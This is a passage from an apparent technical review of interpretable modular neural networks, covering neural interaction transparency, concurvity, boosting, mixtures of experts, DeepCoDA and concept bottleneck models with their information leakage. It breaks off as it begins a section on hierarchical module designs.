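Neural interaction transparency, or NIT, creates such boundaries. It splits a network into parallel blocks and adds up their outputs, and during training it restricts how many features each block can read. Tsang, Liu and colleagues, in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, introduced the method in 2018 after a small experiment with ordinary networks. They trained networks with four hidden layers to compute

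$$y = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$$

The two products are unrelated. In networks trained with common penalties on large weights, units in the first hidden layer mostly responded to one product or the other, but nearly all the second-layer units that responded to either product responded to both. The networks predicted well, but their internal structure did not match the simple sum that produced the data.

In NIT, every block starts out with access to every feature. Each pair of a block and a feature has a gate, a number close to 0 or 1 that multiplies all the weights from that feature into that block. Counting the open gates of block $i$ gives $\hat{k}_i$, the number of features it reads. The penalty is

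$$L_K = \max\left\{\left(\max_i \hat{k}_i\right) - K,\; 0\right\} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{\tilde{B}}\sum_i \hat{k}_i$$

where $K$ is the largest number of features the designer will accept in a block and $\tilde{B}$ is the number of blocks that read anything at all. The first term is zero unless the largest block exceeds the limit. The second is the average size of the blocks in use.

For three blocks with three, two and one open gates, a limit of $K = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is $1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.2$. Closing one gate in the largest block lowers the penalty to about 0.17, so training will close the gate there that matters least for the predictions. Once all the blocks are within the limit and their sizes have settled, the gates stay fixed. A second round of training then starts with new weights and no penalty, and improves only the predictions.

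The open gates then define the sets of features that can interact. If block 7 reads only blood pressure and heart rate, no other feature can change how that block responds to them. But an open gate, like an arrow drawn between modules, only allows an interaction, and the block could still compute a plain sum of its two features. The penalty counts gates, and it discourages needless grouping only indirectly, because two blocks with one feature each have a smaller average size than one block with two. It does not compare how well features predict together and separately, although Quinn and colleagues describe the method as admitting features to a block only when they predict more together.

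Quinn and colleagues class NIT as soft modularity because a penalty shapes the blocks. That label is right for which features enter which block, but the separation between blocks is hard because no weights connect them above the first layer. After the first round of training, the closed gates are hard limits too.

Tsang and colleagues compared networks of 20 blocks with a tree-based additive model and an unrestricted network. In the table, lower errors and higher scores are better. The errors are on a standardized scale, so they can't be compared with those of Agarwal and colleagues.

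| Task | One feature per function | NIT, up to 2 per block | NIT, highest limit tried | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices (error) | 0.506 | 0.448 | 0.43 (up to 4) | 0.445 |
| Bike sharing (error) | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.240 (up to 4) | 0.22 |
| Hospital readmission (score) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 (up to 6) | 0.771 |
| Photos of cats and deer (score) | 0.829 | not reported | 0.860 (up to 20) | 0.860 |

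Pairs of features were enough to recover nearly all the lost accuracy on house prices and most of it on bike sharing. A block with two features is still readable because a reader can view it as a heat map. Nobody can plot a function of 20 pixels, so the blocks lost most of the transparency they were meant to provide when they matched the unrestricted network on photographs.

The readmission model's graphs also showed two odd patterns. The chance of returning to intensive care fell sharply as a patient's lowest temperature approached 40°C, and it fell as a score for the risk of death rose. Tsang and colleagues checked the records and confirmed that both patterns were in the data. Di Cecco recalls a well-known precedent in which an additive model of pneumonia linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The link was an artifact of triage, the way hospitals decide who needs care first. A readable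 module lets a doctor see such a pattern, but the doctor still has to recognize it as an artifact.

Training can also find the wrong interactions. Tsang and colleagues say that several blocks may learn the same set of features, or one block may learn part of another's set. If one block reads income and another reads income and age, either block can represent the effect of income. A variant in *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation* (2020) models single-feature effects in a separate part made of straight-line segments and pushes the blocks towards pairs of features. A reader then knows where to look for each kind of effect, although the separation still depends on a penalty.

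### When two modules can share one effect

The same freedom exists between single-feature modules whenever their inputs are related. Suppose $y = 4x_1$ and a second feature, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$. These two modules predict perfectly for any value of $c$:

$$f_1(x_1) = c\,x_1, \qquad f_2(x_2) = (4-c)\,x_2$$

With $c = 4$, the first feature seems to account for the whole prediction. With $c = 2$, the two features seem equally important, and with $c = 104$ they seem to have huge effects in opposite directions. No amount of data of this kind can distinguish these values of $c$. But the choice matters when the features take different values, because at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ the model predicts $c$.

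Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. It arises when some functions, one per feature, sum to zero for every example in the data. Adding any multiple of these functions to the corresponding modules doesn't change the predictions. Real features seldom meet this condition exactly, but approximate concurvity is common enough to cause trouble.

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) trained neural additive models on data where only the first of two features determined the outcome. The models used the right one when the features were independent, but used both when they were identical. In another experiment, a forecasting model with a daily and a weekly module fitted its data well, but the two modules had learned rapid oscillations that largely cancelled each other out. A reader can spot this by eye in two curves over time, but it may go unnoticed in a table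 of many different features.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset in which the outcome depended directly on three features. One of these, $X_5$, was the square of $X_3$ plus a little noise. A model given the three correct features had an average error of 0.528, and replacing $X_5$ with $X_3$ raised this to 0.539. That difference is about the size of the variation between training runs, so someone choosing between the two models by accuracy could easily pick the one with the wrong feature.

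The problem gets worse when a module's input is richer than a single number. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers a deep network added to a second module that takes known background variables as input. Suppose the network's input is an X-ray and the second module's input is the patient's age. If the network can predict age from the image, it can absorb any part of the age effect, and its estimated contribution can be wrong by an arbitrary amount. Training the two together is not enough to separate their effects. The same difficulty is likely in flat arrangements of named modules for images or text, because these inputs usually contain traces of many concepts.

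### Forcing the contributions apart

Siems and colleagues proposed a penalty on the average absolute correlation between pairs of contributions:

$$R = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\text{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),\, f_j(x_j)\big)\right|$$

It compares the modules' outputs rather than their inputs, so two correlated features can both stay in the model as long as their contributions do not rise and fall together.

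They trained 60 models on Californian house prices with the penalty and 60 without it. The penalty raised the typical error on new data from about 0.58 to 0.64, or roughly 10%, but made estimates of each feature's importance vary less between runs. It also shrank the contributions of population and number of households, which had been large and had mostly cancelled out. Income was nearly unrelated to the other features, and its contribution hardly changed.

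Agarwal and colleagues' unrestricted network had an error of 0.492 on the same dataset. The error of decorrelated additive modules is about 30% higher, but the comparison is rough because the two teams trained and tested their models separately.

The penalty also does not identify which feature is responsible. When Siems and colleagues applied it to two identical features, each model relied on only one, which varied from run to run. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the models used the correct one more often, because the data then contained some evidence of which it was. In the California housing data, the importance of longitude and of latitude split into two clusters across the runs, high in some models and low in others. Someone who trained only one model would see a clean graph with no sign of the alternative.

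Zhang and colleagues found another limitation when they trained models on an outcome that depended on the smaller of two strongly correlated features. A stronger penalty made the two contributions less correlated, but they remained related in a nonlinear way, which correlation does not measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing dependence more generally, and they prefer showing experts a range of equally accurate models to showing them only one. The second suggestion seems better for scientific use, because readers need to know when the data support several explanations.

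### Boosting: a sequence that ends as a sum

Boosting trains its models in sequence but ends with a flat sum. It starts with a constant guess, $F_0$, often the average outcome. Each stage $m$ then has three steps:

1. Subtract the current prediction from the right answer, which leaves the residual $r = y - F_{m-1}(x)$.
2. Train a small model $h_m$ to predict the residual from the original inputs.
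3. Add a fraction $\nu$ of the new model to the prediction: $F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$.

Suppose a house is worth 300, the first guess is 200 and $\nu = 0.5$. The residual is 100. If $h_1$ predicts 80 of it, the estimate becomes 240. The new residual is 60, and if $h_2$ predicts 50 of that, the estimate becomes 265. After $M$ stages the predictor is

$$F_M(x) = F_0 + \nu\sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x)$$

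To price a new house, the computer can run the small models in any order or all at once.

Quinn and colleagues suggest that the order of the stages ranks the features, so that those in the first model matter most. This is reasonable if the first model captures most of the relationship, but with a small $\nu$ it does not. At $\nu = 0.1$, even a first model that predicted every residual perfectly would correct only a tenth of the error, and later stages would reuse the same features many times. Noise can also determine which of two nearly identical features comes first.

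The combined model is easier to interpret when each small model is a stump, a decision tree that splits once, on one feature. Suppose three stumps add 0.4 if income exceeds 5, subtract 0.1 if the building is over 30 years old, and add 0.3 if income exceeds 8. Adding the two income stumps together gives one step function, which is 0 for incomes up to 5, 0.4 for incomes above 5 and up to 8, and 0.7 above 8. As Di Cecco notes, any number of boosted stumps can be combined this way into one function per feature. In Di Cecco's version, each stage can use any feature, whereas explainable boosting machines, the best-known models of this type, cycle through the features in turn.

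Larger trees can't be collapsed this way, because a tree that splits on income and then on age can contain an interaction between them. The predictor is still a flat sum, but of perhaps a thousand unnamed trees. A flat arrangement makes a network readable only if it has few modules or a reader can merge them into a few.

### Ensembles and disentangled representations

An ensemble trains several models on the same task and averages their predictions. Quinn and colleagues count it as hard modularity because the architecture keeps the members separate, although the members don't each handle a different concept. If five models value a house at 250, 260, 265, 270 and 280, a reader can easily trace the average of 265 to the five estimates, but no model accounts for income or location in particular. The spread of the predictions is more useful. Agarwal and colleagues overlaid the curves from an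 ensemble of additive models so that a reader could see where they agreed and where they diverged.

Disentanglement is meant to divide a network's internal representation by concept without using separate modules. A training objective encourages different parts of the representation to stand for different concepts, such as an object's shape and colour. Quinn and colleagues class this as soft modularity because the concepts may not separate completely. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that the main difficulty is enforcing the separation without needing much labelled data or losing flexibility.

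One of the designs in their survey, the Backpack language model, comes close to an additive model of text. It stores several fixed lists of numbers for each vocabulary item, meant to capture its different senses. Given a passage, it computes a weight of zero or more for each sense and adds up the weighted lists to predict the next word. An engineer can inspect or edit one sense at a time because the lists are the same in every context, but the weights vary with context and come from a large network.

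### Mixtures of experts and the router

A mixture of experts applies input-dependent weights to whole modules:

$$y = \sum_m p_m(x)\, f_m(x)$$

Each $f_m$ is an expert, and the weights $p_m(x)$ usually sum to 1. A separate component, the router, computes the weights from the input. No expert takes another's output as input, so the arrangement is flat, but each expert's contribution now also depends on the router.

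Suppose one expert prices a house as a city property, at 400, and another prices it as a rural property, at 200. The router gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the estimate is 350. If the house were further from the centre and both experts ignored distance, they would still output 400 and 200, but the router might change the weights to 0.25 and 0.75, lowering the estimate to 250. A reader who plotted only the experts' outputs would wrongly conclude that distance made no difference to the estimate.

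For a single input $x$, calculus splits the response into two parts:

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \sum_m p_m(x)\, f_m'(x) + \sum_m p_m'(x)\, f_m(x)$$

The first sum is the change in the experts' outputs with the weights held fixed, and the second is the change in the weights with the outputs held fixed. An explanation that leaves out the router therefore leaves out the second sum. If the router is itself a deep network, "the city expert had a weight of 0.75" correctly describes the estimate but doesn't explain why the weight was 0.75.

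The example uses soft routing, which runs every expert. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* notes that this suits ordinary training methods but is highly inefficient. Hard routing runs only a few experts, which saves computation and encourages specialization but is harder to train. The router may be unstable, or may settle on a few experts and rarely use the rest. The Switch Transformer, a language model, uses hard routing to send each token (a word or part of a word) to a single expert.

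With a single expert of weight 1, the second sum disappears as long as the router's choice stays the same. A reader can then explain small changes in the output from that expert alone. If the choice changes, the output can jump, and the reader can trace that jump only to the router.

Luthra (2026) argues in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* that explicit routing decisions let people inspect a system's reasoning. These decisions do leave a record of which expert ran, which an ordinary network lacks. But Gao and colleagues point out that designers of standard mixtures usually train the router to spread the load evenly over the experts, not to group inputs in ways people would find meaningful. Knowing that expert 5 ran explains little if it handles a mixture of punctuation, Spanish verbs and dates because it had spare capacity.

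### Language models with experts named by design

Designers can avoid such arbitrary groupings by deciding in advance what each expert is for. Gao and colleagues survey several language models of this kind. Apollo-MoE organizes its experts by language family. Task-Based MoE and THOR-MoE give the router information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer the task from the text alone. RoMA uses a softer method, aligning the router's decisions with a numerical representation of the task. The survey does not report how accurate these designs are or how far their experts specialize.

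Flat arrangements differ in how much a reader can infer from an expert's name. In what Ruder and colleagues call fixed routing, the designers choose which expert handles each input. If one expert receives all the Italian and Spanish texts and nothing else, a reader knows which inputs shaped it, but not whether it learned grammar, facts about Italy and Spain, or something that every other expert learned too. When a learned router merely receives the name of the task, the reader can't be sure even which inputs shaped each expert, because the router may learn to ignore the name.

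Other designs, such as MONET and MxD, leave the naming until later. They use hundreds of thousands of very small experts, each meant to respond to a single concept that a person can then identify. A small expert is easier to describe than a large one, but no reader could go through them all. Gao and colleagues add that having so many experts makes training sensitive to routing imbalance and may leave some of them underused.

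### Stacked layers of experts

Language models that use experts typically have many layers of them, so the model as a whole is sequential even though each layer is flat. The experts within a layer work side by side, but their output feeds the router and experts in the next layer. An expert in layer 20 named "medicine" therefore receives input that the experts chosen in the previous 19 layers have already transformed.

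With 8 experts in one layer and one in use at a time, a token can take 8 routes. With 8 experts in each of 32 layers, it can take

$$8^{32} = 2^{96} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{28}$$

This count includes only the choice of experts, not the ways an influence can bypass a layer through the running sum. If the router picks two experts per layer instead of one, each layer has 28 possible pairs, which gives $28^{32}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{46}$.

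For any one token, a list of 32 numbers from 1 to 8 identifies every expert that ran, and an engineer can compare the lists for two tokens to see where they differ. General statements about the routes are much harder to support. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would use at most about one in 8 quadrillion of the possible routes, even if every token took a different one. A new sentence can easily combine experts in a way that never occurred in training, and testing each expert separately would not reveal how that combination behaves.

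## Sequential arrangements: modules that pass results forward

A sequential arrangement has to run its modules in order for every new input, unlike boosting, whose final model is a flat sum. DeepCoDA, the gut bacteria model, chains only two modules and is small enough to work through completely.

### DeepCoDA's first module: ratios between bacteria

A sequencing machine reads a sample of the genetic material in a gut, so the data show only each species' share of the total, not its amount. If a patient has 4, 10 and 6 units of bacteria $a$, $b$ and $c$, the data show 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If $c$ then doubles, the shares of $a$ and $b$ fall to 0.15 and 0.38, although their amounts have not changed.

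Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *DeepCoDA*, simulated a disease in which three of four bacteria multiply and the fourth stays the same. A regression on the absolute amounts correctly gave the fourth bacterium no weight, but a regression on each bacterium's share of the total gave it a large weight, because its shrinking share was enough to tell the sick from the healthy.

Ratios avoid this problem, since $a/b$ is 0.4 whether one measures amounts or shares, and whatever happens to $c$. Each node in DeepCoDA's first module computes

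$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log x_1 + \beta_2 \log x_2 + \dots + \beta_D \log x_D$$

and training pushes the weights $\beta_1$ to $\beta_D$ to sum to zero. With weights of ½, ½ and −1, and $\beta_0 = 0$, the example gives the same value from amounts and from shares:

$$\tfrac12\log 4 + \tfrac12\log 10 - \log 6 = \log\frac{\sqrt{40}}{6} \approx 0.053$$
$$\tfrac12\log 0.2 + \tfrac12\log 0.5 - \log 0.3 = \log\frac{\sqrt{0.1}}{0.3} \approx 0.053$$

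Dividing each amount by the total, 20, turns the amounts into shares and subtracts $\log 20$ from every logarithm. This changes $z$ by $-\log 20$ times the sum of the weights, so $z$ stays the same if the weights sum to zero. If the last weight were −0.9, the weights would sum to 0.1, and $z$ would be 0.23 from the amounts but −0.07 from the shares.

DeepCoDA penalizes the square of the sum of the weights, which makes the sum only approximately zero. The paper describes the penalty's multiplier as very large but sets it to 1. Subtracting the average weight from every weight would have made the sum exactly zero.

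### DeepCoDA's second module: weights for each patient

The recommended version of the first module outputs five of these log-ratios per patient. The second module contains a small network with 16 hidden units, which takes the five values and computes a weight for each. The prediction is then

$$s = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_5z_5$$

In the data on inflammatory bowel disease, a positive sum means the model predicts the disease. In a simplified example, a patient has two log-ratios, 1.2 and −0.5, which the model weights by 0.8 and 0.3. The contributions are 0.96 and −0.15, which add up to 0.81, so the model predicts the disease because of the first log-ratio.

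The weights change with the log-ratios, so the weight of 0.8 is not the effect of raising the first log-ratio by one unit. In the bowel disease model, the fourth weight rose along with the fourth log-ratio, so the contribution was roughly $z_4^2$. If the weight equals $z_4$, then at $z_4 = 2$ the weight is 2, but a small increase in $z_4$ raises the sum by about four times that increase. The fifth weight followed the third log-ratio, so the contribution was roughly $z_3z_5$, and the network has no rule for dividing that product between the two log-ratios. The design that DeepCoDA borrowed for this module had a penalty to keep the model nearly linear around each input. Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues left out the penalty and limited the size of the network instead, which was easier to train on small datasets.

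The DeepCoDA paper tested its method on 25 datasets with a median of 220 samples, using 13 to choose the settings and 12 to check them. The method predicted about as well as simpler ones, and the paper claims no more than that, since its aim was explanations for individual patients. It also concedes that the ratios were less simple than hoped, and some contained 144 of the 153 bacteria in the data. Only five numbers pass between the modules, but a reader who wants to know what one of them means may have to go through a list of 144 powers.

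### Concept bottleneck models

DeepCoDA finds its own ratios. Designers who already know which concepts matter can label them in the training data and make the interface out of them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied chains of this kind, with a module $g$ that predicts concepts from an input and a module $f$ that predicts a label from the concepts alone:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \hat c \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \hat y$$

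The hats mark predictions, as opposed to the true concepts $c$ and label $y$. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two modules:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the true concepts, and fits $f$ to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to predict the label from the output of $g$.
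- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where $L_Y$ measures the errors on the labels, $L_C$ measures those on the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

They used about 36,000 data points from a study of knee arthritis, with ten concepts graded by radiologists. They also used about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary network without concepts.

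| Training | Knee X-rays (typical error on a scale of 0 to 3) | Birds (wrong species) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on X-rays, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On birds, joint training closed most of the gap, but it used $\lambda = 0.01$, which lets $g$ shift the concepts fairly freely towards whatever helps $f$.

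Concepts can also protect a model from misleading clues. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the concept models misclassified 48 to 50%. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training.

### Correcting a concept by hand

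Since $f$ receives only the concepts, a user can overwrite one of them and rerun $f$. Suppose $f$ computes the severity of arthritis as $0.2 + 0.5 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{spurs}$, and $g$ outputs 2 for both concepts, so the prediction is 2.0. If a radiologist recognizes that the supposed spurs are an image artefact and sets that value to 0, the prediction drops to 1.2.

Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections using the recorded concept values. On X-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved the results on bird photographs, though the team acknowledges that those results are optimistic. They had given every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so each correction described the species rather than the bird in the photograph.

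How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were correct, because its $f$ was trained on true concepts. An $f$ trained on the outputs of $g$ may never have received an exact 0 or 2. In one joint model with a small $\lambda$, putting in the true concepts slightly increased the error. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports a larger failure on the SkinCon dataset, where corrections increased the average error after sequential and joint training, whichever concepts the researchers corrected first.

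Correcting a concept changes the model's prediction, but Koh and colleagues caution that this is different from changing the knee itself. Swelling, for example, could be an excellent sign of arthritis without causing it.

### How a concept comes to carry more than its name

Correct values can increase the error because of leakage, where the interface carries information beyond what its names say. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens and one of its concepts is "black wings". Leakage could arise like this:

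1. Both species have black wings, so the true concept is 1 for every photograph and is no help in telling them apart.
2. The module $g$ outputs a probability, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. It can output 0.90 for crows and 0.97 for ravens with perfect accuracy on the concept.
3. Joint training rewards this difference, because $f$ can put a threshold at 0.93 and name the species.
4. A helpful user looks at a crow, confirms that it has black wings and changes 0.90 to 1. The model now calls it a raven.

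The probabilities from $g$ can carry information beyond the named concepts even without joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every digit. They trained $g$ first, without the odd/even labels, and then trained $f$ on its probabilities. The predictions from $f$ were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

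This happens because a probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. A digit that looks somewhat like a 4 gets a higher probability than one that looks nothing like it, so the two probabilities showed roughly where each digit lay among the others. Concepts defined by random boundaries through the data also leaked information, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

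Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled value to the interface to hold the extra information. In a toy task that depended on three concepts, they labelled two and intended the unlabelled value to represent the third. It did not reliably capture the third concept, and it sometimes contained information about the labelled ones.

### Detecting and measuring leakage

The simplest test is to round the probabilities to 0 or 1 and see whether the label predictions become less accurate. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) applies this test to datasets whose concepts are unrelated to the labels. Accuracy was high with the original probabilities and fell to about 50% after rounding, so the information about the labels was in the exact probability values.

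*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. If crows and ravens are equally common, knowing that a bird has black wings leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether the model's output was 0.90 or 0.97 leaves none. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, which is all the information there is about the label.

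Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score each concept separately by comparing the predicted values with the true ones:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The "black wings" score is $(1-0)/1 = 1$, the maximum. A second score applies the same idea to pairs of concepts, to detect whether "black wings" also contains information about beak shape.

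Leakage scores are useful because ordinary accuracy can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the labels with an accuracy that rounds to 100%. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model was as accurate as a label module trained on true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. They regard a drop in accuracy after correction as proof of leakage in models like these, but a model that shows no drop may still have leakage.

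Other groups have proposed different measures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label and checks whether their predicted values reveal more about the label than their true values do. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier they used to estimate it, and they validated it mainly on synthetic data.

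A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the scores of Parisini and colleagues for four designs, each trained once. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and two richer designs scored about 0.1. A design called ECBM scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its predictions don't rely on information leaking through the concepts.

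### Reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to several design choices. Leakage increases when training puts too little weight, $\lambda$, on the concepts. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage at first, but leakage levelled off above zero, and training tended to fail when $\lambda$ exceeded about 10. Leaving out concepts that the task needs also raised leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons they ran.

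A linear $f$ lets a reader look up the weight of each concept. But if the label depends on a combination of concepts, a linear $f$ can't represent it, and training tends to build the combination into the concept values instead. This happened in 7 of their 9 comparisons, and it made the concept values less faithful to the concepts they are named for.

Richer interfaces are another source. Concept embedding models represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single probability. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger supervision of the concepts made these lists contain more information about other concepts. Earlier work on the bird data had found that removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts left the accuracy of such models almost unchanged, so they can't have depended much on the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation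 sufficient if it keeps everything about a concept and minimal if it contains nothing else. The usual concept loss rewards only sufficiency, which helps to explain these results.

The strictest remedy combines independent training with rounded values. Parisini and colleagues treat this design as free of leakage by construction, and their leakage scores for it were close to zero. Rounding alone is weaker, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. Independent training prevents this kind of leakage because $f$ is not trained on the output of $g$ and so cannot learn to use the information in $g$'s mistakes.

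### Narrow interfaces and side channels

A strict interface passes only the listed concepts forward, so no $f$ can separate two species that share every attribute on the list. Designers can measure this limit before building the network by training a flexible model to predict the label from the true concepts. When Parisini and colleagues removed a substantial share of the concepts from the bird data, such a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84%.

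Many designers add a side channel, a second route from the input to $f$ that avoids the concepts:

$$\hat y = f(\hat c, r), \qquad r = \psi(x)$$

The module $\psi$ can pass on whatever the concepts omit, but the interface no longer guarantees that two inputs with the same concepts get the same prediction. Corrections also become less reliable. Suppose the predicted severity is the sum of a spur concept and a side-channel value, and both are 1 because the image seems to show a spur. A radiologist who sets the concept to 0 expects a severity of 0, but gets 1 because the side channel still reflects the spur. Koh and colleagues raised this objection in 2020. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also describes side channels as improving accuracy but weakening both interpretation and correction. CB-LLM, a language model in the survey by Gao and colleagues,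 has a side channel and uses an opposing training objective to remove concept information from it.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers have been too strict. Most real datasets lack some important concepts, and a model that is inaccurate as a result will have few users. He adds a term to the training loss that measures the label errors when all the true concepts are supplied:

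$$L_{\text{int}} = \text{average of } L_Y\big(f(c, r),\, y\big)$$

This teaches $f$ to use correct concepts when it has them, so the side channel need only supply what they lack.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird data with 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds, and a model with a side channel of 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3%. The side-channel model's concepts were about as accurate as the strict model's, and correcting them improved its predictions. He also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. The average was 4.5 for two strict models trained from different starting points, and it fell to 2.0 when the side-channel model was trained without the extra term.

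These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are weaker evidence for traceability. A correction that helps on average can still go wrong for one patient, and 500 unnamed values with small weights can together outweigh five named ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain even a strict model's predictions. That seems wrong for a strict model with rounded values. Its predictions depend only on the concepts, so the concepts fully explain them, including the many mistaken ones, though they can't explain the true label.

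Parisini and colleagues conclude the opposite about incomplete lists. If the concepts don't suffice and nobody can label more, they would not use a concept-based model for that dataset. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, where the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't record. If the model's value for tumour grade also encodes a guess about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes that guess too. The choice probably depends on the use. A birdwatcher would want the extra 26 percentage points, but a doctor who has to justify a treatment may not.

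### How errors travel along a chain

If each stage of a chain is right 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the result, then a three-stage chain is right 86% of the time and a ten-stage chain 60%. This calculation, often used to argue against long chains, can be far too pessimistic because it assumes that every mistake is fatal.

The independent bird model got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or almost four of the 112 attributes for an average photograph. If the mistakes occurred independently of one another and any single mistake led to the wrong species, the model would identify the species correctly in only about 2% of photographs. It did so in 76%. Its second module can evidently identify the species despite a few wrong attributes, and many of the mistakes may also occur in the same difficult photographs.

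Errors can also grow as they pass through later stages. If the second stage multiplies its input by 3 and the third by 2, an error of 0.1 in the first stage's output becomes 0.6 at the end. The weakness of independent training is that a stage can fail on even slightly unusual inputs if its training never included them. Sequential training lets $f$ adapt to the typical mistakes of $g$, but ties $f$ to that version of $g$.

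When a single network without named stages makes a mistake, an engineer can't see where it began. A readable interface helps locate the fault, as the five scores did in the video classifier. Labelled concepts allow two further checks. If correcting the concepts fixes the label, the fault lies in $g$. If even a flexible model trained on the true concepts makes the same mistake, the list of concepts is probably incomplete.

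Leakage undermines this procedure. A radiologist may judge a spur value of 0.9 correct even though the information encoded in its decimals is wrong. The engineer would then blame $f$ for a fault in $g$.

### A readable middle stage for retinal scans

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw et al., 2018) describes the best-known medical system with this structure, which diagnoses eye disease from three-dimensional scans of the retina. The first network turns a scan into a map that labels each point as one of 15 kinds of tissue, disease sign or image artefact. The second network takes only this map as input and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The map is much larger than a set of ten concepts, but an eye doctor can look at it as a picture.

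The division also saved labelling work. The first network learned from 877 scans with hand-marked tissues, and the second from 14,884 scans with a diagnosis. On 997 new patients, the system's referral advice was wrong for 5.5%, an error rate similar to that of the best of the eight experts who judged the same cases.

De Fauw and colleagues then tried scans from a different manufacturer's machine, and the error rate rose to 46.6%. The new images looked different, but retinas had not changed, so the first network was the likely cause. The team retrained it with 152 marked scans from the new machine and left the second network as it was. The error rate fell to 3.4% on a test of 116 patients. With a single undivided network, an engineer would have had no comparable reason to retrain only one part, and would probably have needed new scans with diagnoses.

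Later work on the same kind of data relaxed the bottleneck. *Predicting conversion to wet age-related macular degeneration using deep learning* (Yim et al., 2020) combined a model that read the tissue maps with another that read the raw scans. The goal was to forecast whether a patient's second eye would develop a severe form of the disease within six months. At one setting, the system flagged 80% of the scans from eyes that went on to develop this form and correctly cleared 55% of the others. Doctors do not yet know every early sign of this change, so a map of known tissues might well omit some. The raw scans may supply them, but they bypass the map, so a doctor who finds nothing wrong with the map can no longer conclude that a wrong prediction came from the stage after it.

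## Hierarchical arrangements: modules built on other modules

In the retinal system, one network produces a tissue map and a second takes it as input. If a hospital attached more modules to the same map, such as one to estimate the patient's age and one to schedule the next scan, the chain would become a tree. Quinn and colleagues expect hierarchies to help readers because people naturally organize concepts hierarchically. Some networks that answer questions about pictures arrange their modules in trees that follow the structure of the question, but the largest hierarchies of named modules come from biology, where databases already list which genes belong to which processes.

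### A shared trunk with one module per output

In the simplest tree, a single module, the trunk, feeds a separate module, or head, for each output. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a network that reads a DNA sequence and predicts how strongly each of several proteins binds to it. If $x$ is the sequence, $T$ the trunk and $H_j$ the head for protein $j$, then

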